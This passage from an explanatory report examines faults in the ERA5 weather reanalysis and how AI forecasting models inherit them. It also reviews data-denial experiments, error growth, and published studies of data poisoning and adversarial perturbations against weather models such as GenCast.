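If the forecast model is biased, adding a new instrument can cause a sudden change in the record. No satellite data constrained the top of the stratosphere until the end of June 1979. In the months before that, ERA5 is several degrees warmer there than ERA-Interim, and its temperature drops sharply when the data begin. Another drop, over the winter of 1984–85, coincided with a handover between two satellites, but Simmons and colleagues had not found the cause by 2020.

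Production methods can also cause jumps in the data. ECMWF made ERA5 in several parallel runs, each covering different years, and then joined them. At the join in January 2000, where the error statistics changed, ERA5's temperature fell by about 3 °C at 48 km and rose by a similar amount at around 35 km.

The table gives further examples from Simmons and colleagues and from ECMWF's documentation.

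| Place | Period | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| About 40 km up, worldwide | 1979 to 2019 | Differs from the Japanese reanalysis JRA-55 by up to 6–8 °C early on and 4–5 °C in the last few years |
| About 12 km up, especially over the US and Europe | Late 1990s onwards | Too warm, probably because of aircraft thermometers; tests suggest several tenths of a degree |
| Great Lakes | Before 2014 | Air too cold in winter and too warm in summer |
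| Mainly tropical oceans | Whole record | Surface wind speed jumps at 09:00 and 21:00 UTC, where assimilation periods meet |
| A few recurring locations | Up to a few times a year | Surface winds of up to about 300 m/s |
| Small, scattered areas | Occasional | Extremely heavy false rain |

The false winds are easy to filter out because the strongest surface gust ever measured outside a tornado was 113 m/s, but the aircraft bias is much harder to detect from any single value.

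ERA5 includes ten parallel versions whose spread indicates how uncertain it is. The spread grows in earlier decades and in poorly observed regions, such as the southern hemisphere before satellites. ECMWF warns that the spread is too small, and except for sea temperature, it covers only random errors. All ten versions use the same forecast model, so they can have nearly the same bias where there are few instruments to correct it. A preliminary extension back to 1950 had a large surface bias over Australia before 1970, and ECMWF later replaced that extension.

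### Finding and correcting an error

ECMWF releases a preliminary version of ERA5, called ERA5T, about five days behind real time, and the final version two to three months later. The two are normally identical. They first differed in late 2021, because false snow depths from Central Asia had entered the assimilation. ECMWF emailed users and directed them to a notice on its forum (ECMWF, 2021). According to ECMWF's documentation, the final data for 1 September to 13 December 2021 differ from ERA5T mainly in snow depth and soil moisture over Central Asia, and less in air temperature there.

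The correction also changed winds far from Central Asia. EMD, which supplies data and software to the wind industry, compared the two versions for September. Its *Important* (2021) reports that monthly average wind speeds typically differed by less than 0.1 m/s, but individual hours differed by as much as 10 to 15 m/s. Both figures are plausible, because a small change in ground conditions in one region can alter the timing of a later storm elsewhere without raising the average wind speed. An AI model would treat most of these hourly differences as noise. False snow that persists in the data could do more harm, because a model could learn the wrong relationship between snow and air temperature.

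Snow data from the Alps caused a second correction, for July to October 2024, according to EMD's *Important* (2024). *2024 Jul-Oct Wind Speed and Solar Radiation Differences* (Thøgersen, Sørensen and Ahsbahs, 2024) found that the changes in wind were about as large as in the first correction. In 2025 a notice on ECMWF's forum said that ERA5 data from 1 January 2025 had been degraded and that a correction was under way. By then the notice about July 2024 had about 12,000 views, whereas ERA5 has hundreds of thousands of users, according to Hersbach, who leads the work on it. Some users will have learned of the July 2024 fault by email or from a supplier such as EMD, but others may have missed it.

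These corrections don't cover the whole archive. ECMWF improved its checks on snow data from September 2021, but acknowledges that false snow depths may have affected earlier ERA5 data. The final data also overwrote the faulty preliminary data in its public data store, so nobody can download the old version there to test how it affected a model. GRIB, a common file format, labels each field as preliminary or final. The other common format, netCDF, has no such label when a file contains only one of the two, so a researcher with an old netCDF file may be unable to tell which version it holds.

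ECMWF instead kept both versions of the data affected by the cold stratosphere error. Stepaniak wrote in *ERA5.1* (2020) that ECMWF did not plan to offer ERA5.1 through the public data store, and that the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) was preparing its own copy. Users of the main download therefore got the faulty years unless they knew to replace them.

Errors can also enter a dataset after it is produced. NCAR (2021) reported in April that some ERA5 files in the public data store had become corrupted. ECMWF replaced them, but NCAR then had to find and replace 206 grids in its own copy. Anyone else who had downloaded the corrupted files would have had to do the same.

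### What a trained model keeps

The seven cold years make up 16% of the period ECMWF used to train AIFS, and any developer who trained on the main download from 1979 onwards also included them. The effect on ordinary forecasts is probably small, because AIFS and Pangu-Weather go up to only 50 hPa, about 20 km, which includes part of the cold layer but not the worst faults near the top of the stratosphere. Tuning on recent analyses should also weaken what AIFS learned from those years. A developer could measure the effect by training the same model twice, once with ERA5.1 in place of the faulty years, and comparing the forecasts with balloon data.

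Errors that persist throughout the archive are harder to remove, because a model has no better years to learn from. Krüger, Schäfler and colleagues (2022), in *Vertical structure of the lower-stratospheric moist bias in the ERA5 reanalysis*, examined one such error, an excess of water vapour just above the troposphere in the middle latitudes. *Characterising extratropical near-tropopause analysis humidity biases* compared operational analyses from ECMWF and the UK Met Office with balloon measurements. On average, both centres' analyses had about 170% of the observed humidity around 1 km above the boundary between the troposphere and stratosphere. The two centres use different forecast models, so training on a second archive would not necessarily remove a bias like this.

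ERA5 is also weak on violent weather. When Storm Egon reached northern France in January 2017, instruments recorded a maximum gust of 40.6 m/s, but ERA5 gives 32.7 m/s, 19% too low. If a model were trained to predict gusts from ERA5, the lower figure would be its target. ERA6 has a finer grid and gives 38.7 m/s, according to Hersbach, Bell and colleagues in *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*.

ERA6 also addresses several of the production faults. It corrects the forecast model's stratospheric bias during assimilation, using a neural network for the years before 2007. It also accounts for balloon drift and gives each production run an extra year to settle before its data are used. ECMWF expects to publish the first data, from 2007 onwards, towards the end of 2027. Developers will then have to retrain their models to benefit. ERA6 will also have new errors, which users have not yet had years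 to find.

### Scoring a model against its own training data

Because scores against ERA5 reward inherited bias, they can make a better model look worse. Suppose ERA5 is 1 °C too warm at some location. One model has learned this bias and also makes random errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. A rival has no bias but slightly larger random errors, of 1.6 °C. If the errors are independent, the typical error is

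√(random error² + bias²)

where the bias is measured relative to whatever the forecast is scored against.

| Model | Error against ERA5 | Error against the true temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the bias | 1.5 °C | 1.8 °C |
| Has no bias | 1.9 °C | 1.6 °C |

ERA5 ranks the two models in the wrong order. Its own random errors would complicate the sum but would not remove the problem.

The Indian study by Gupta and colleagues shows how closely a model's scores can depend on its training data. For forecasts up to a day ahead, GraphCast's errors were lowest when measured against ERA5. At longer ranges, they were lowest against ECMWF's operational forecasts, probably because its developers had tuned it on five years of those forecasts.

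Gupta and colleagues found larger errors when they compared forecasts with weather stations than with ERA5. Some of the extra error arises because a station measures a single point, while ERA5 describes a 30 km grid square. A fixed mismatch should matter less as a forecast gets worse, but the gap widened with the length of the forecast, and by 15 days the errors against stations were about twice those against ERA5. Stations also record more local variation than a grid can, which may explain part of the widening, so the share of the extra error that models inherit from ERA5 remains unknown.

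Rainfall gives clearer evidence that models inherit ERA5's errors. ERA5 uses no rain measurements from India, so its rainfall there comes from the physics-based model. Gupta and colleagues compared GraphCast, AIFS and GenCast with both ERA5 and Indian rain gauges. All three produced a mix of light and heavy rain close to ERA5's, with more light rain and less moderate and heavy rain than the gauges recorded. The time-averaged predictions of GraphCast and AIFS also correlated more strongly with ERA5 than with the gauges.

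Gauges miss some rain, especially in strong wind, which could explain why the models seemed slightly too wet overall. It can't explain why they forecast too little heavy rain, since missed rain makes the measured downpours look weaker than they were. Another possible cause is training to reduce squared errors, which favours averaged forecasts. But GenCast's training doesn't favour them, and its rainfall still resembled ERA5's. Inheritance from ERA5 is therefore the most likely explanation for much of the shared error, although averaging rain over a grid square probably contributes.

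### Whether models trained on one archive fail together

Forecasters often combine models because independent errors partly cancel. If every model has errors with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the average of N models has an error of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If seven models each have an error of 2 °C and their errors are uncorrelated, their average has an error of about 0.8 °C. A correlation of 0.5 raises that to 1.5 °C, and adding more models could not reduce it below 1.4 °C. The models would also agree with one another more closely than their accuracy justifies, so a forecaster might be too confident.

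The results from India only partly support the claim that models trained on one archive fail together. The three rainfall models all missed extreme rain in Kerala in late July and made similar errors in the balance of light and heavy rain. Temperature forecasts varied much more. Gupta and colleagues started seven models from the same ERA5 state on 15 July 2022, and the forecasts for the next day differed by several degrees in places. Only FourCastNet tended to produce impossible values after nine or ten days.

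Even when models fail together, the archive may not be the cause. In the July 2022 test, all seven models were 1 to 2 °C too cold over the plains of northern India and 1 to 2 °C too warm over the Western Ghats. Gupta and colleagues measured these errors against ERA5, so the models can't have inherited them from a bias in ERA5. Similar designs could be responsible. GraphCast and AIFS, for example, are both graph neural networks, which pass information between neighbouring points on a mesh. Another possible cause is that the weather that day was hard to predict from the starting state.

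A shared archive seems more likely to give models the same long-term biases than the same mistakes on a particular day. A stronger test would be to train each of several model designs on both ERA5 and an independent reanalysis, then measure the models' errors against station data. If models that share only an archive had much more similar errors than models that share only a design, the archive would be the better explanation for the shared errors.

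### AI climate models and false trends

Some AI models simulate the climate for years or decades, including Google's NeuralGCM and a version of the Allen Institute for AI's ACE2, both trained on ERA5. A bias in ERA5 that barely affects tomorrow's forecast can matter a great deal in these simulations if the bias changes over time.

An artificial jump can look like a trend. If a temperature record jumps once, halfway through, and is otherwise flat, the straight line that fits it best has a slope of

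1.5 × jump ÷ length of record

A false jump of 0.3 °C in the middle of a 40-year record creates a false warming trend of 0.11 °C per decade, more than half the real rate of surface warming in recent decades. An error of 0.3 °C would be hard to notice in a daily forecast because other errors are larger.

ERA5's temperature trends are more reliable at some heights than at others. Simmons and colleagues found that at around 20 km, reanalyses differ from one another by much less than the temperature changed over the 1980s and 1990s, so the overall cooling there is well supported. At about 16 km, the differences between reanalyses before 2006 are as large as the temperature changes. They considered global averages in the upper stratosphere problematic for all but the latest ten or so years of the record, even after the repair in ERA5.1.

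A climate model doesn't necessarily copy a false trend. Warming of 0.2 °C per decade is about 0.00001 °C per six-hour step, far too little to stand out from a model's errors at each step. Models mostly get long-term change from inputs that vary slowly, such as sea temperature or carbon dioxide. But a model may learn to link these inputs to an artificial change in the archive that happened at the same time, and then continue the false trend as carbon dioxide rises. Scoring the simulated trend against ERA5 would reward this mistake. Separate balloon and satellite records are a better check if their own corrections are sound.

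Even if the archive were accurate, past data might not represent a warmer future. The climate scientist Rasmus Benestad (2026) raises this concern in *AI/ML climate magic?* about downscaling, which turns coarse climate projections into local ones, but it applies to any model that has to go beyond the conditions in its training data.

### Data poisoning

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data. It could make a model worse in general, or teach it a particular mistake, such as missing a type of storm. Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) consider the risk to weather models in *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper they wrote at the technology company Eviden for Destination Earth, a European Union programme to build digital models of the planet. ECMWF published it in February 2026.

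They call poisoning "quite impractical" because an attacker would need to be able to change the training data, and the change would affect only models trained afterwards. They add that the data are usually well-documented historical records such as ERA5, in which alterations "could be detected easily". They know of no attack on an AI weather model outside theoretical studies, and they consider manipulation of the data used to start a forecast the more serious threat.

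The argument about access is convincing for ERA5's master archive but weaker for the many copies that developers download and convert for their own use, because someone could change one of those with access only to that copy. An altered copy would no longer match the others, but someone would have to compare them to find the difference. NCAR identified its 206 damaged grids after somebody reported the problem.

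The claim that poisoning would be easy to detect is less certain, since Mahendran and colleagues describe no experiment that tests it. ERA5's accidental faults are a rough guide. ECMWF found the stratospheric bias during production, but false snow data may have entered the archive for years before their effects became noticeable. The snow data were already wrong when they reached the assimilation, so every copy of ERA5 contained the same error and comparing copies would not have revealed it. A deliberate change to the observations could escape detection in the same way, but it would also have to pass quality control, and other observations would dilute its effect. The judgement that poisoning ERA5 is impractical seems sound, mainly because it would be difficult to do and any result would take a long time to appear.

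Mahendran and colleagues make an exception for continuously retrained systems, where they think such attacks "might be of some relevance". With frequent retraining, altered data would affect a working model sooner, and the model would learn from recent data that few people have examined. Both snow faults were found while the affected months were still preliminary, so a model retrained every week could have learned from them before ECMWF issued its corrections. A continuously retrained direct-observation model would be even more exposed, because assimilation would not first have compared each reading in its training data with a background.

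Current operational models are only partly exposed in this way. ECMWF and NOAA retrain for particular upgrades, and most of the data they use are years old. But both centres tune their models on recent operational analyses, which fewer outsiders have audited than ERA5. Tuning made up only about 3% of the training steps for the first operational AIFS, but it came last, so errors in those analyses could affect the model more than that share suggests. Waiting a few months before training on new data would give the centres time to find faults like those of 2021 and 2024, but the models would be slower to reflect real changes in the instruments or the climate.

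## Experiments that withhold observations or adjust the starting state

Researchers measure how much a forecast depends on current observations by changing the data behind it, running it again and comparing the results. An audit of ERA5 can't show this dependence. Some experiments leave out one kind of observation, such as all aircraft reports. Others keep every observation and alter the starting state.

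### How a data-denial experiment works

In a data-denial experiment, researchers run a forecasting system twice over the same past period, usually several months. The control run uses all the observations that the centre normally uses. The other run is identical except that the researchers withhold one group of observations. Each analysis supplies the background for the next, so the effect of the missing data builds up over the first days and then levels off. The researchers start forecasts from both series of analyses and compare the errors at each range. The weather is the same in both runs, which removes the difficulty that made the pandemic's natural experiment hard to interpret.

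The choice of reference can bias the comparison at short range. The control's analyses include the withheld observations, so scoring both runs against them favours the control. Scoring each run against its own analyses can favour the denial run, because an analysis with fewer observations stays closer to the background, which makes the short forecast look more accurate than it was. Direct measurements, such as balloon readings, are a fairer reference where they exist. After several days, the forecast errors are much larger than the differences between the analyses, so the choice matters less.

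Other instruments often partly make up for lost observations. Suppose a background and two thermometers have independent errors, each with a standard error of 1 °C. The average of n such estimates has a standard error of 1/√n °C.

| Available | Error of the analysis | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Background and two thermometers | 0.58 °C | – |
| Background and one thermometer | 0.71 °C | 22% |
| Background only | 1.00 °C | 73% |

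Two separate denial tests, each removing one thermometer, would each show a 22% increase in error. Those increases add up to just under 45%, but losing both thermometers increases the error by 73%. Tests that remove one instrument at a time can therefore understate the harm from an event that removes several. Jamming near a war zone, for example, can affect balloons, aircraft and radio occultation together.

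### What physics-based systems depend on

Satellites matter most where there are few other instruments. In tests that ECMWF published in 2007, withholding all satellite data shortened the useful forecast range by about three days in the southern hemisphere but by less than one day in the northern. ECMWF later reran its forecasts of Hurricane Sandy, which struck New Jersey in October 2012. Without data from polar-orbiting satellites, the forecast made five days ahead showed the storm staying out at sea. In a broader set of tests from 2019, microwave sounders contributed more than any other type of satellite instrument.

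These figures are out of date. ECMWF has upgraded its model and data assimilation many times since 2007, and radio occultation now supplies far more data, so losing any one source probably does less damage today.

In NOAA's latest available test without drifting buoys, from last winter, most of the percentage increase in error had disappeared two days into the forecast. Part of that decline occurs because total error grows with time, so the same extra error becomes a smaller share of it. The weather two days ahead also depends on air that was far away at the start, much of which satellites had measured. ECMWF's older test of aircraft data fits the same pattern.

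Each denial test takes months of simulated forecasting, so centres also use a cheaper method called forecast sensitivity-based observation impact (FSOI). It compares the error of a forecast that includes the latest observations with the error of one that starts from the background alone, then divides the difference among the observations. For each one,

impact = departure × average sensitivity

where the sensitivity is how much the squared forecast error changes for a small change in that observation. If a reading is 2 °C above the background and the sensitivity is −0.1 per degree, its impact is −0.2, which means that it reduced the error. FSOI can rank millions of readings at once, but it describes their effect while all the others are present. It can't show how well the others would cope if one group disappeared.

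### The impact of observations on GraphDOP

In a physics-based system, FSOI needs a companion model that traces errors backwards in time, which programmers have to write and maintain. For a neural network, the training software already supplies the derivatives needed. Laloyaux and colleagues used these derivatives in 2025 to study GraphDOP, ECMWF's direct-observation model. They trained a reduced version on data from selected instruments for 2013 to 2021, and calculated observation impacts for January and February 2023.

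Most types of data reduced the error of 12-hour forecasts. Two microwave channels, one sensitive to the surface and one to humidity, were among those that helped most. Two other microwave channels made the forecasts worse, possibly because they mix signals from the surface and the air that the model could not easily separate. Surface-pressure readings in remote places, including the oceans, had more impact than those in Europe and the United States, where readings are plentiful. Physics-based systems respond in much the same way.

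The ranking depends partly on how error is measured. This test counted errors in everything GraphDOP predicts, without weighting, so the instruments that produce the most data dominated the result. When the researchers scored only temperatures about 1.5 km up at balloon stations on the Antarctic coast, the balloons ranked highest in one-day forecasts. Their temperature readings at that level accounted for about 3% of the change in error, against 2% for an infrared satellite channel and 1% for a microwave channel. In four-day forecasts, the balloons' share fell to about 0.5%, while the satellite channels' shares rose to 3% and 2%.

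An accurate observation can also appear harmful. The reduced GraphDOP was a few tenths of a degree too cold over northern Canada. A reading colder than the model's forecast tended to reinforce that bias and raise the error, even if the thermometer was right. A centre that discarded readings with a poor FSOI record could therefore lose good data and keep the model's bias.

This was a sensitivity analysis, not a denial experiment. Laloyaux and colleagues suggest removing consistently unhelpful channels or stations from either the training data or the data used to start a forecast, but note that nobody had yet tried it.

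### Denial tests in FuXiWeather2

In *FuXiWeather2*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) withheld observations from the Chinese AI model of that name. One of its two neural networks combines observations with a six-hour background to make an analysis, and the other produces the forecast. Over a year from July 2023, its ten-day forecasts beat ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on 91% of the measures compared, with each system scored against its own analyses.

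For the denial tests, the researchers removed one satellite instrument at a time while the system ran through that year, then compared the analyses with ERA5. They tested two versions of the assimilation network, one trained only on real satellite observations and another also trained on simulated data that filled gaps in the record for radio occultation and two Chinese microwave sounders.

In the version trained on real data, removing almost any instrument increased the error, but removing radio occultation or either type of microwave sounder had surprisingly little effect and even improved some variables. In the version with simulated training data, removing radio occultation made the analysis worse for almost every variable and height, and removing either type of microwave sounder also had a much larger effect. The satellites, the year and the test were the same, so only the training explains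 the difference.

Xu and colleagues think that the first network learned too little from instruments that were often missing from its training data, and that the second exaggerates the importance of the same instruments because the simulated observations lacked realistic errors. They warn that such experiments can't simply be read as a ranking of the instruments. A denial test on an AI system measures how much that system has learned to use an instrument, which may differ from how much useful information the instrument supplies. The result could still help a centre prepare for the loss of an instrument, if the centre tests the version it runs, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which satellite to stop funding.

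Because the researchers scored the analyses against ERA5, an observation that corrected one of its errors would also count as harmful.

### Inserting perfect data into four AI models

Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, instead asked how much a forecast would improve if one kind of data were perfect. An OSSE, or observing system simulation experiment, uses artificial observations to estimate the value of instruments that may not exist yet. The idea goes back to 1969, when Jule Charney and colleagues fed correct temperatures into a simple physics-based model and found that its winds moved closer to the correct ones.

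The 2026 study started four AI models on 1 February 2023 and ran each for 60 days. By day 30 the forecasts no longer tracked the real weather. The researchers then began replacing only the temperature throughout the model's atmosphere with values from a reanalysis every six hours. If a model had learned how temperature and wind depend on each other, its winds should have improved too. In other runs they replaced the winds and checked the temperature. The table gives the reduction in error compared with an undisturbed run.

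| Model | Average across variables and experiments | Wind at 2°N after correcting temperature | Wind at 60°N after correcting temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prithvi WxC | 52% | 31% | 44–52% |
| Aurora | 46% | 52% | 33% |
| FourCastNet V2 | 43% | 6% | 26% |
| GraphCast | 21% | 8.5% worse | 15% |

Correct winds generally helped more than correct temperatures, as they had in some physics-based experiments in the 1980s. But accurate temperatures made GraphCast's tropical winds worse, and inserting them at all 37 levels made the model unstable, producing winds of almost 1,900 m/s near the South Pole. Leaving out the top 11 levels prevented the instability. The cause is uncertain, but the failure shows that accurate values can degrade a model's forecast if they don't fit the rest of its state.

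Three of the models also received temperatures with realistic errors, typically of 0.7 to 2 °C. Their winds improved almost as much as they did with perfect data, with a difference of at most 3.5 percentage points. This is reassuring about random errors but is little evidence about persistent ones, such as those from a satellite that always reads 1 °C too warm. Persistent errors would be a harder test, because the researchers drew new errors every six hours and much of their effect could average out.

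The percentages also make the models look somewhat better than they are, because the comparison run had no skill left and even a 50% reduction leaves a large error. Each model ran from a single date, and Diggikar and colleagues caution against reading much into differences of a few points. GraphCast's weakness in the tropics is more convincing because it recurred across several variables. Overwriting a whole field is also very different from assimilating sparse observations.

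### How small differences grow

Two forecasts that start almost identically drift apart because the atmosphere is chaotic. If their difference doubles every T days, a starting error e reaches a harmful size E after

T × log₂(E/e) days

Halving the starting error then always adds another T days to the forecast, so better observations could in principle extend forecasts without limit. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that in the real atmosphere each improvement in the starting state adds less time than the last, because errors on small scales grow faster than errors on large ones. If the first halving adds two days, the next one day, the next half a day, and so on, the total gain cannot exceed four days. Meteorologists call this limit the "real" butterfly effect, and they usually put it at about two weeks for daily weather.

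The fast growth usually begins in storm clouds. A tiny change in temperature or humidity shifts where a thunderstorm forms, which changes where it releases heat. Waves carry the disturbance outwards, the surrounding winds adjust, and within days the difference can affect whole weather systems.

AI models mostly lack the fast first stage of disturbance growth. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that small disturbances in Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, grew at the same modest rate whatever their size, while in a physics-based model the smallest ones grew much faster. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to the training data. ERA5 leaves out the smallest scales, and most models learn from snapshots at least six hours apart, so they learn little about the fast processes.

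The evidence comes partly from the four versions of Pangu-Weather, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. Tiny disturbances grew slowly in the 24-hour version but fast in the 1-hour version, where the smallest grew fastest. But the 1-hour version's forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. Some of that loss must come simply from the number of steps, since the 1-hour version takes 24 times as many and adds a little error at each one.

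A test with a simplified mathematical atmosphere separates the two explanations better. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained twelve networks of the same design on data with different amounts of detail. With complete data, disturbances grew rapidly, as in the true system, and forecasts of the large-scale variables had about seven times the error of forecasts from the network trained on the least detailed data. Leaving out fine detail may therefore be one reason AI forecasts are so accurate.

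The newest ensemble models behave more realistically at large scales. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) ran 50-member ensembles from four of them, starting on 26 June 2021. For features thousands of kilometres across, the spread of the winds grew much as it did in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For features about 400 km across, NeuralGCM, which combines physics with machine learning, started with less than a tenth of the physics-based ensemble's spread and remained below it throughout. The other three, including ECMWF's AIFS ENS, already had their full spread at that scale by the first output, so the experiment couldn't test how they would amplify tiny differences. Chen and colleagues conclude that the AI models have difficulty reproducing fast early growth, but the evidence at this scale comes mainly from NeuralGCM and from one start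 date.

### Adjusting the starting state

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, found that GraphCast is highly sensitive to some changes in a forecast's starting state, even if AI models barely amplify tiny errors. They made a forecast from ERA5, compared it with what later happened, and calculated how a small change in each starting value would alter the error. They then adjusted all the values slightly to reduce the error and repeated the process, first for a two-day forecast and then for longer ones.

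They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. The adjustments cut the squared error of ten-day forecasts by an average of 86%, and by at least 77% in every case. An 86% cut in squared error is a cut of about 63% in typical error, because √0.14 is about 0.37. For a subset of 61 dates with longer adjustments, forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern stayed useful for 27.5 days.

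No forecaster could use this method as it stands, because it needs the weather the forecast is supposed to predict. It also doesn't establish that the adjusted states were closer to the truth, because an adjustment could correct an error in ERA5 or offset a fault in GraphCast. When the researchers gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, on day four. If the adjustments had mainly corrected the weather data, more of the benefit should have carried over.

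Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tested this further with 36 starting dates from 2017. Adjusting only the starting state reduced the squared error over ten days by 79%. Adjusting only a small set of numbers inside GraphCast for each date reduced it by 76%, and adjusting both reduced it by 80%. Therefore, one can't tell from a large improvement whether the data or the model was at fault.

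They then tested changes to the starting state in Pangu-Weather and kept only those that improved both models' forecasts. The table shows how the adjusted states affected errors in the pressure pattern about 5.5 km up, over ten days.

| Changes to the starting state | Error reduction in GraphCast | Error reduction in Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Any that helped GraphCast | 79% | 14% |
| Only those that helped both models | 31% | 21% |

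The starting states that passed the test in the second model are more likely to contain real corrections to the weather data, although both models learned from ERA5 and could share its errors. In the same paper, Vonich and Hakim question their earlier view that the 30-day forecasts show weather is predictable for longer than meteorologists thought. Some of the improvement may be overfitting, because the method adjusts millions of starting values to match a known outcome.

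### Why noise fades and some patterns grow

A weather model amplifies some patterns of error and suppresses most others, so it can damp random noise and still respond strongly to calculated adjustments. Winkler and Denhard (2025), in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, demonstrated both effects in the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather. Every day for three months, they added random noise to the starting state. The resulting difference in the forecast shrank sharply in the first step and took about four days to regain its original size. They also searched for patterns that the model amplifies, by repeatedly running disturbances through it and using the results to build new ones. These patterns grew from the start, mostly along the jet streams and in temperatures near the ground.

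A calculation with invented numbers reproduces this behaviour. Suppose a disturbance can combine 100 independent patterns, and each day the model doubles one of them and shrinks the other 99 to a fifth of their size. Random noise contains equal amounts of all 100, but a disturbance of the same total size could consist entirely of the growing pattern.

| Day | Random noise | Growing pattern only |
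|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 8 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 16 |

The noise shrinks sharply at first because most of it lies in patterns that decay. The growing pattern survives and takes three to four days to bring the noise back to its original size. The model is equally chaotic in both columns.

Vonich and Hakim's method looks for changes to the starting state that matter to the forecast, so it favours patterns like the one in the right-hand column. The damping also allowed fine-grained noise to build up in their adjusted states, because the model erased the noise in the first step and it had almost no effect on the score. In the 2026 study, they added a penalty to keep the noise out.

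The shape of an error therefore matters as well as its size. Independent errors at scattered stations resemble random noise, and an AI model would probably suppress much of what assimilation let through. A bias shared by all instruments of one type is more dangerous because it can cover a large region smoothly. Assimilation can also smooth a single bad reading by spreading its effect to neighbouring places. None of these experiments used errors modelled on recorded instrument faults, so how much such faults would grow in an AI forecast remains unmeasured. An attacker could also choose the pattern of an error deliberately.

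### Whether dropping assimilation removes a safeguard

Direct-observation models do not use a background, the previous forecast against which ECMWF's assimilation checks each reading. Xu and colleagues argue that omitting it reduces accuracy, because a network that estimates the atmosphere from the latest observations alone is not stabilized by the previous forecast and performs poorly where observations are sparse. They therefore kept a background in FuXiWeather2. They did not test how either design handles faulty readings.

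A system can keep a background without using it for quality control. FuXiWeather2 screens observations before they reach the network by comparing each with the average and spread of similar observations in a broad latitude band. It rejects most types of reading only if they are more than four standard deviations from the average. If temperatures in a band had a standard deviation of 10 °C, a thermometer reading could be 40 °C from the average and still pass. ECMWF's check against a background can flag a reading as suspect when it is only 5 °C from the background. FuXiWeather2's network may still learn to discount a reading that disagrees with the background, even if the reading passes screening.

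Results from GraphDOP hint that a model can learn to discount outlying readings without separate assimilation. Laloyaux and colleagues plotted the impact of wind readings against their departure from GraphDOP's previous 12-hour forecast. Impact rose with departure up to a point, as in a physics-based system, then fell for the most extreme departures. If a model always gave readings the same weight, impact should keep rising, so the fall suggests that GraphDOP had learned to give outlying readings less weight. ECMWF's variational quality control also reduces their weight, but by explicit calculation.

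The evidence is thin because it comes from a reduced model, extreme readings are rare, and FSOI relies on an approximation that becomes less accurate as departures grow. A learned safeguard would also depend on which faults were in the training data. This version of GraphDOP trained on observations up to the end of 2021, before the false balloon positions over the eastern Mediterranean appeared.

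Slow instrument drift may be a bigger weakness than outliers. ECMWF's assimilation keeps re-estimating the bias of each satellite instrument, while FuXiWeather2 learns these corrections during training, from the readings and a label for the satellite. If an instrument started to drift after training, the learned correction could be wrong until somebody retrained the network. A purely direct-observation model could have the same problem. ECMWF's older method can also fail, as ERA5's cold stratosphere showed, but staff can inspect its explicit bias estimates.

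A centre could drop assimilation from the forecast and still check incoming observations. GraphDOP's previous forecast predicts what each instrument should measure, and Laloyaux and colleagues used these predictions to calculate their departures. A separate program could use them to flag suspicious readings before the next forecast. The researchers also propose quality control based on FSOI, but this requires a later reference to measure the forecast error, so it is better suited to finding instruments that repeatedly make forecasts worse than to stopping a bad reading when it arrives.

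Direct-observation models currently omit a safeguard that engineers can inspect and adjust, and only one diagnostic supports the claim that they learn an equivalent. A better test would give GraphDOP and ECMWF's assimilation system the same faulty observations from the archive, such as those from a drifting sensor or a misplaced balloon, and measure how much each forecast changed.

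## Simulated manipulation of the data that start a forecast

Security researchers have calculated small changes to a starting state that make an AI model produce a false forecast. Computer scientists call this an adversarial attack. Unlike data poisoning, it changes only the data that start a forecast, not the trained model. All the published tests are simulations on archived weather data.

### Extreme events created and hidden in GenCast

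In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) tested GenCast, Google's ensemble AI model, on ERA5 data with grid points one degree apart, or about 110 km at the equator. They randomly chose 100 of the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, including Los Angeles, Leipzig and Suez, and a time in 2022 for each. They then altered the data describing the atmosphere two days before that time to see whether GenCast would forecast extreme wind, heat or rain.

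The researchers set the threshold for an extreme event at roughly the departure from normal that an average place would exceed in one year out of a hundred. On average, GenCast's forecasts crossed that threshold for wind, temperature and rain when the noise in the starting state rose by less than 0.1%, relative to the typical error of the background. Rain needed the smallest change. At the largest increase the study allowed, 0.25%, the forecasts gained an average of 30.7 m/s of wind, 24.6 °C or 221 mm of rain in 12 hours. Places far from the equator needed somewhat larger changes.

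The paper's experiments made very small changes to the data in a great many places at once, and these changes could cover the whole globe. The abstract describes the alteration as less than 0.1% of the measurements, but this percentage refers to the amount of added noise. The finding therefore doesn't show that a few false readings would be enough, and the simulated changes are very different from what happened at the Paris thermometer.

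Imgrund and colleagues also tried to hide three real disasters from forecasts that started two and a half days before each one peaked. GenCast had correctly forecast the heavy rain from Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020. After they altered the starting data, the rain disappeared from the target region and the forecast storm rained itself out over the ocean. For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the alteration moved the forecast landfall away from New Orleans.

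The European heat wave of 2006 also vanished from the forecast, but less convincingly. GenCast predicted summer temperatures of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which a forecaster would probably question. The heat also disappeared from areas outside the target region. Imgrund and colleagues take this as a sign that the model removes the whole event plausibly, but it also gives forecasters more places to notice something odd.

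### How hard the changes were to detect

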